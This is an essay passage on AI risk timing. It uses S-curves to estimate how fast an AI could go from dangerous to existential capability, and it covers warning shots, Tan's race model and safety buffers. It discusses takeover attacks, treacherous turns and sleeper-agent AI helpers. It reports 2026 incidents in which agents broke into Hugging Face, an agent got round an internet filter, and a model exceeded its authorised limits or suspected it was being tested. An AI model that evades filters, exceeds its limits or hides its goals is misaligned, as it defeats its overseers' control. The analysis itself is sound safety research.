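A score of 90 per cent requires a lead of 382 points, and 10 per cent means trailing by 382. The computer therefore had to gain about 763 points, which takes 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years it would have gained 500 points, and the grandmaster would still score 34 per cent. The starting point is doubtful too, since IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

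The change took fifteen years, more than a third of the 40-year record that Jones describes, so it was not very sudden. In the essay's other historical example, 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, though steam engines had been improving since about 1700. That looks sudden compared with two centuries of engine development, but people still had 20 years to adjust.

The argument itself survives these corrections, because AI could move along its curve much faster than chess programs did. The time it takes is:

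time from 10% to 90% = width of the curve ÷ pace of progress

Two measurements of recent AI give very different estimates of how much models must improve for their scores to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. The smaller estimate comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, on which scores rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent between two models about 11 points apart on Epoch's index. If these scores lie on an ordinary S-curve like the one in chess, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 8 points, or seven months at 14 points a year.

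METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete suggest a flatter S-curve. The tasks that a model completes half the time are typically about five times as long as those it completes 80 per cent of the time. On such a curve, the task length a model can manage has to double about 7.4 times before its success rate on a given task rises from 10 to 90 per cent. If it doubles every four months, that takes two and a half years.

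| Capability | Width of the curve, from 10% to 90% | Pace | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a grandmaster at chess | 763 Elo points | 50 a year | 15 years |
| Completing a task in METR's tests | 7.4 doublings | 3 a year | 2.5 years |
| Playing the games in ARC-AGI-3 | 8 points on Epoch's index | 14 a year | 7 months |

The 2026 essay's programming example is closer to the bottom row. Its author judged that Claude was somewhat useful for writing software in February 2025 and had transformed the work nine months later. METR's curve may look flatter than it should because it combines many kinds of task, and some short ones are hard for models.

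Nobody knows which curve AI's progress at outwitting humanity would resemble. Unlike a fixed test, people adapt to an opponent. In chess terms, the result depends on the difference between the two ratings, so if people improved half as fast as AI, the change would take twice as long as it would if they didn't improve at all.

### From one skill to a whole attack

An S-curve describes how quickly one capability becomes reliable. It does not show how large the gap is between the first dangerous capabilities and the existential level, because two capabilities could each become reliable quickly but many years apart.

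However, we can use the curves to estimate the gap in a simple case. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it succeeds half the time at each step of an attack, such as breaking into a system or persuading someone to help. Suppose also it reaches the existential level when the whole attack succeeds half the time. If the attack has n equally hard steps and the AI has to succeed at every one, its chance of success at each step has to rise from 0.5 to 0.5^(1/n).

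| Steps in the attack | Success needed at each step | Gap if progress follows the ARC-AGI-3 curve | Gap if progress follows METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None | None |
| 5 | 87% | 3 months | 13 months |
| 20 | 97% | 5 months | 22 months |

In this model, a long and complicated attack would become possible less than two years after its individual steps became dangerous. The gap would be longer if the AI had to be almost certain of success before it acted, and shorter if it could repeat a failed step without anyone noticing.

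The assumption of equal difficulty is the one most likely to be wrong. OpenAI's models reached both of its cyber tiers within seven months, while Anthropic's still lacked the scientific judgement for CB-2 after 18 months. If an attack needed both skills, AI would reach the existential level only once it had the slower-developing one, and the gap could be far longer than the table shows.

The 2026 essay gives several reasons to expect less delay than that. The relevant skills tend to improve together, automated research could help an AI fix its own weaknesses, and there may be dangerous skills that nobody is testing for. Untested skills make the gap especially hard to measure, since AI could have passed the dangerous level in one of them years before anyone recorded it.

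## What does the size of the gap mean for warnings and safety margins?

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that shows people a larger danger. The longer the gap between the dangerous level and the existential level, the more warning shots people can expect, and the more time they have to respond to each one.

Suppose that once AI passes the dangerous level, it causes serious disasters at random times, at an average rate of one a year. The chance of at least one disaster during a gap of t years is then 1 − e^(−t).

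| Length of the gap | Average number of disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 year | 1 | 63% |
| 5 years | 5 | 99% |

If the gap lasts three months, AI will probably reach the existential level before any disaster alerts people. Even if a disaster happened on the first day, governments would have very little time to respond. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they took five months to agree a treaty on notifying one another of nuclear accidents, and eight years to agree one on the safety of nuclear power stations.

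A long gap has drawbacks too. The disasters themselves do harm, and a commenter on *Success without dignity*, an essay about how humanity might avoid catastrophe by luck, pointed out that when progress is slow, more people end up with powerful AI, which makes it harder for everyone to agree on what to do.

### Getting it right the first time

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that warnings will not be enough. Developers can test their control methods only on systems too weak to win a conflict with humanity. Those methods must then work the first time on a system that could win, because nobody could correct a failure.

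In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains this with Mars landings. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until a spacecraft enters the atmosphere. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres up.

In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, Collier objected to this reasoning that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes this passage and replies that people might learn something useful from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but that the "it" in the book's title is an AI that can succeed, and people won't get another chance if they get that one wrong.

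Both sides could be right. Gradual progress gives people many attempts at handling AI safely before it reaches the existential level, but those attempts don't test AI above that level. The two sides disagree about how much people can learn from these attempts about handling more dangerous AI.

MacAskill thinks tests reveal a lot, partly because developers can try a model in a wide range of situations. A commenter on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered that developers can't test it in the situations that matter. The worry is that an AI will behave well while it is weak and turn against people once it is strong enough to succeed, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* similarly says that much of our trust in today's models comes from their inability to seize power.

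In the comments on Bensinger's essay, *A reply to MacAskill*, MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 40 per cent. He asked how anyone could be confident that all present work, including work that capable AI systems help with, will be insufficient. Another commenter asked how anyone could be confident that it will be enough.

The first-try argument is a good reason not to be confident of success, but it does not show that failure is likely. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1 in 1976, succeeded. But its engineers understood the physics of landing far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI system, so Viking's success is only mildly encouraging.

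MacAskill's reply also depends on how fast AI improves. He expects that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do now. A gap of 30 points on Epoch AI's index would take about two years to cross at the current rate of 14 points a year, but five to nine months at the speed he expects.

Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, doubts that people would use even a long gap well. He describes companies that stumble into each mishap, find a quick patch and carry on until the next one. That is tolerable while the mishaps are small, but they grow as the systems become more capable, and the systems also get better at working around safety measures.

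### Help from AI before the danger

People could also use AI to make AI safer during the gap. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that much depends on whether AI systems that can help with this arrive before one that can kill everyone.

Alexander expected AI systems as capable as great scientists to come before one that could invent superweapons alone and in secret, which would have to be more capable than Einstein or von Neumann. His illustrative dates were the 2030s for the earlier systems and the 2040s for the "world-killer". Millions of the earlier systems could work on safety with plenty of computing power and human help, while a hostile AI would have to hide. If they warned that someone could turn a certain virus into a weapon, others could develop vaccines against it in advance. Alexander still put the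 risk of extinction at about 33 per cent.

The time he has in mind may cover only a small part of the gap. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at 60 points on the earlier number line, becomes useful for safety research at 290 and reaches the existential level at 300. The gap is 240 points, but people have useful help for only the last 10.

Alexander says this period could be shorter if AI jumps past the useful stage in a single step, or if superweapons are easier to invent than he expects. If a system only slightly better than the best human scientists could build nanotechnology, there would be hardly any time between the useful systems and one that could end civilisation.

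The AI helpers might also be hostile. Alexander compares such systems to sleeper agents, who behave like loyal citizens until they can do damage. If people asked them how to make AI safe, they might give a convincing but wrong answer. How bad this would be depends on how easily people can check the answer. Checking can be hard. Many students can use Newton's theory of gravity, but it took Einstein to find its flaw. Some kinds of safety work are easier to check. For example, people could test a tool for reading an AI's internal processes on many systems whose workings they already knew.

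Bensinger expects very little from AI helpers. He thinks slightly superhuman systems would be stumped, make no visible progress, mislead people by mistake or deliberately work against them. He also thinks an AI that can't notice that its goals differ from ours probably can't do the research either.

That assumes the two abilities arrive together, and the uneven progress of recent models gives some reason to doubt it. But Mythos 5.2 has difficulty judging which scientific ideas are new, which is a problem for Alexander's plan because safety research requires that judgement.

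### When a barely capable system fails

If the first system past the existential level is only slightly past it, that could protect people, because a system barely able to end civilisation would often fail. Suppose the existential level is the point at which an attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and the first system past it scores 2 points higher on Epoch's index. That system's attack would succeed about 25 per cent of the time if success rises as steeply as scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games did, or about 13 per cent of the time if it follows the flatter curve from METR's tests.

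Failed attacks protect people only if they respond. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, and q the chance that people prevent all further attacks after one fails. If they don't, another system tries with the same odds. The chance that an attack eventually succeeds is:

p ÷ (p + q − pq)

| Chance that people respond well enough after a failure | Eventual catastrophe if each attack has a 25% chance | Eventual catastrophe if each attack has a 75% chance |
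|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 97% |
| 50% | 40% | 86% |
| 90% | 27% | 77% |

A weak attacker is as dangerous as a strong one if people rarely learn from the weak one's failed attacks but nearly always learn from the strong one's. Failed attacks also give no protection if the AI can judge its own chances and waits for better ones. Alexander's sleeper agents would do that, so people relying on an obvious failed attack to alert them might never see one.

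### Do fixes carry over?

The 2022 essay raises the worry that fixes for weaker systems would not carry over to stronger ones. Alexander's hopeful scenario instead assumes that whatever works for one generation of AI will more or less work for the next.

Even if fixes nearly always carry over from one generation of models to the next, they are more likely to fail at some point over a long gap, because it contains more generations. Suppose a method of control has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each step to a new model, and each step is 2 points. Its chance of surviving a gap of 6 points, which is three steps, is 0.95³, or 86 per cent. Over 30 points, which is 15 steps, the chance falls to 46 per cent.

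A long gap is still better if people can find and repair the failures. If they catch four out of five in time, the risk at each step falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the chance of getting through all 15 steps rises to 86 per cent. The value of a long gap therefore depends on whether people can see the failures. Users notice at once when a chatbot gives rude answers, but they may not notice when an AI hides its goals.

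Mythos 5.2 behaved better in its test enclosure, which suggests that safety training can keep up with capability, but this is less certain because the model suspected it was being tested.

### Do warnings change behaviour?

Alexander was not very optimistic that people would react sensibly if they caught a few hostile systems. They might conclude that one cake-making robot had gone wrong and the others were fine, much as a car company may deny a fault and refuse a recall. But the alarm over fairly mild misbehaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 encouraged him a little, and he noted that people switched very quickly from underreacting to overreacting during the coronavirus pandemic.

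Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason why even a well-understood warning might not slow a race. In his model, two rivals are each deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI first. V is the value of the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, C the cost of a catastrophe to each rival, I the cost of deployment, and S the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The expected payoffs are:

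- **Deploying first:** (1 − S) × πV − (1 − π) × C − I
- **Letting the rival deploy first:** S × πV − (1 − π) × C

A global disaster harms both rivals no matter who causes it, so the catastrophe term is the same in both lines and cancels out when a rival compares the two choices.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the winner takes all of it, deploying the AI costs 10 and it has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A warning shot then persuades both rivals that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 500.

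| | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy first | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| After the warning | −130 | −200 | 70 |

Both rivals expect the race to leave them worse off, but each expects to suffer less if it wins, so the warning frightens them more without giving either a reason to wait.

A warning can even speed up rival developers. If each believes that its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, the warning raises the advantage of deploying first from 120 to 170.

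According to Tan, a warning shot will slow the race only if it leads people to change the payoffs. One way is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for it. In the example, a liability of 350 would remove the advantage of going first. Another is to share the prize. If the loser received half, going first would not be worth it. Tan accepts that no company could pay for the end of the world, so he wants developers to deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate.

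The model leaves out the option that would be best for both rivals in the example, which is for neither to deploy, so that each gets 0. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will not stop. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND, in which rivals choose before the race begins and can have a stable reason to cooperate if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain. An early warning may therefore do more good than a late one, which is another advantage of a long gap.

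A warning might also show that a catastrophe is more likely, not just that it would be worse. If the warning lowered π from 80 to 40 per cent for both rivals, the advantage of going first would fall from 70 to 30, so both would still have a reason to race, but a weaker one.

### The warnings of 2026

Tan's current draft dates from May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the events that followed are a modest test of its prediction.

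OpenAI and Anthropic both reacted by pausing some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

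In September an OpenAI agent got round a filter on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in new safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

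These decisions involved real sacrifices, but they did not obviously slow the field. At the recent pace, a two-week pause forgoes about half a point of progress on Epoch's index. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the break-in. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and by December Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

The political response left the payoffs largely unchanged. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it creates neither the liability nor the shared prize that Tan recommends. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's chief executive,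 Sam Altman, agreed. But the only step that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to was giving outside evaluators a place inside their organisations.

Tan broadly predicted all this, though the pauses show that warnings can have some effect without a new law. A company whose agents break into another business risks lawsuits and lost customers. Those losses fall mainly on that company, so they do not cancel out as the losses from a global catastrophe do.

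The companies also gave up little by pausing, because the race was not yet winner-takes-all. The lead changes hands every few weeks, and a company that falls behind can still sell its models. The real test of Tan's model would be a warning that came when the leading companies believed that coming second meant losing everything.

### Safety buffers

Developers can act before a disaster by setting a warning level below the level they want to avoid, testing for it, and stopping when a model reaches it. The distance between the two levels is a safety buffer.

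The buffer has to be wide enough that a model can't pass from below the warning level to above the danger level between two tests. A model that seems to be just under the warning level may already be above it by the size of the measurement error, and it will improve further before the next test. So:

buffer ≥ growth rate × time between tests + measurement error

For example, suppose capability grows by 14 points a year on Epoch's index and developers test every three months, so that it grows 3.5 points between tests. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 extends 3.3 points above its score, so the buffer should be at least 6.8 points. If developers needed two months to stop after a bad result, they would have to add another 2.3 points.

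OpenAI's models took about seven months to go from High to Critical in cyber, which is about 8 points on Epoch's index at the recent pace. If High is the warning level and Critical the level to avoid, tests every three months would be enough, with only about five weeks to spare. This comparison is rough because Epoch's index does not measure hacking.

Faster progress requires a larger buffer or more frequent tests. If AI improved ten times as fast, developers testing every three months would need a buffer of 38 points. To keep the buffer at 6.8 points, they would have to test every nine days.

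Sudden jumps cause a similar problem. A buffer that allowed for a step as large as o1-mini's 6.6 points would need to be 9.9 points. Testing models partway through training would help, because developers could catch a large rise before it was complete.

If the gap between the dangerous level and the existential level is narrower than the buffer, the warning level must be below the point where AI does any serious harm. For example, if the gap is 5 points and the buffer is 6.8, developers would have to stop 1.8 points before AI became dangerous, with no disaster to justify the decision.

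### What developers have promised

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would halt development, but does not say how wide it should be. She suggests testing at regular intervals, such as every three months, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a set amount. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for software improvements.

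She listed the increases in effective compute that triggered new tests under three companies' rules: twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. If computing power grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so these increases can be roughly converted into time and points.

| Growth in effective compute between tests | Time between tests | Gain on Epoch's index | Buffer needed |
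|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 months | 3.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Fourfold | 6.7 months | 7.8 points | 11.1 points |
| Sixfold | 8.7 months | 10.1 points | 13.4 points |

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included an explicit buffer of this kind. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to set its warning level so that reaching the danger level would take a further sixfold increase. Using the figures in the table, that buffer would equal about 10 points, slightly less than the 11 needed at today's pace.

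Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now stop only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Tan's model would predict that change, since a company that stops alone gives up the prize without removing the danger. OpenAI's High and Critical tiers can serve as a warning level and a danger level, but the company defines them by what a model can do, not by a measured distance between them.

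Companies now release models so often that tests before each release may come more frequently than the compute rules require. But a test before release comes too late for a model that has already been in use inside the company for months. It can also underestimate what a model can do once it gets better software, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, so a buffer has to allow for what people might add to a model after testing.
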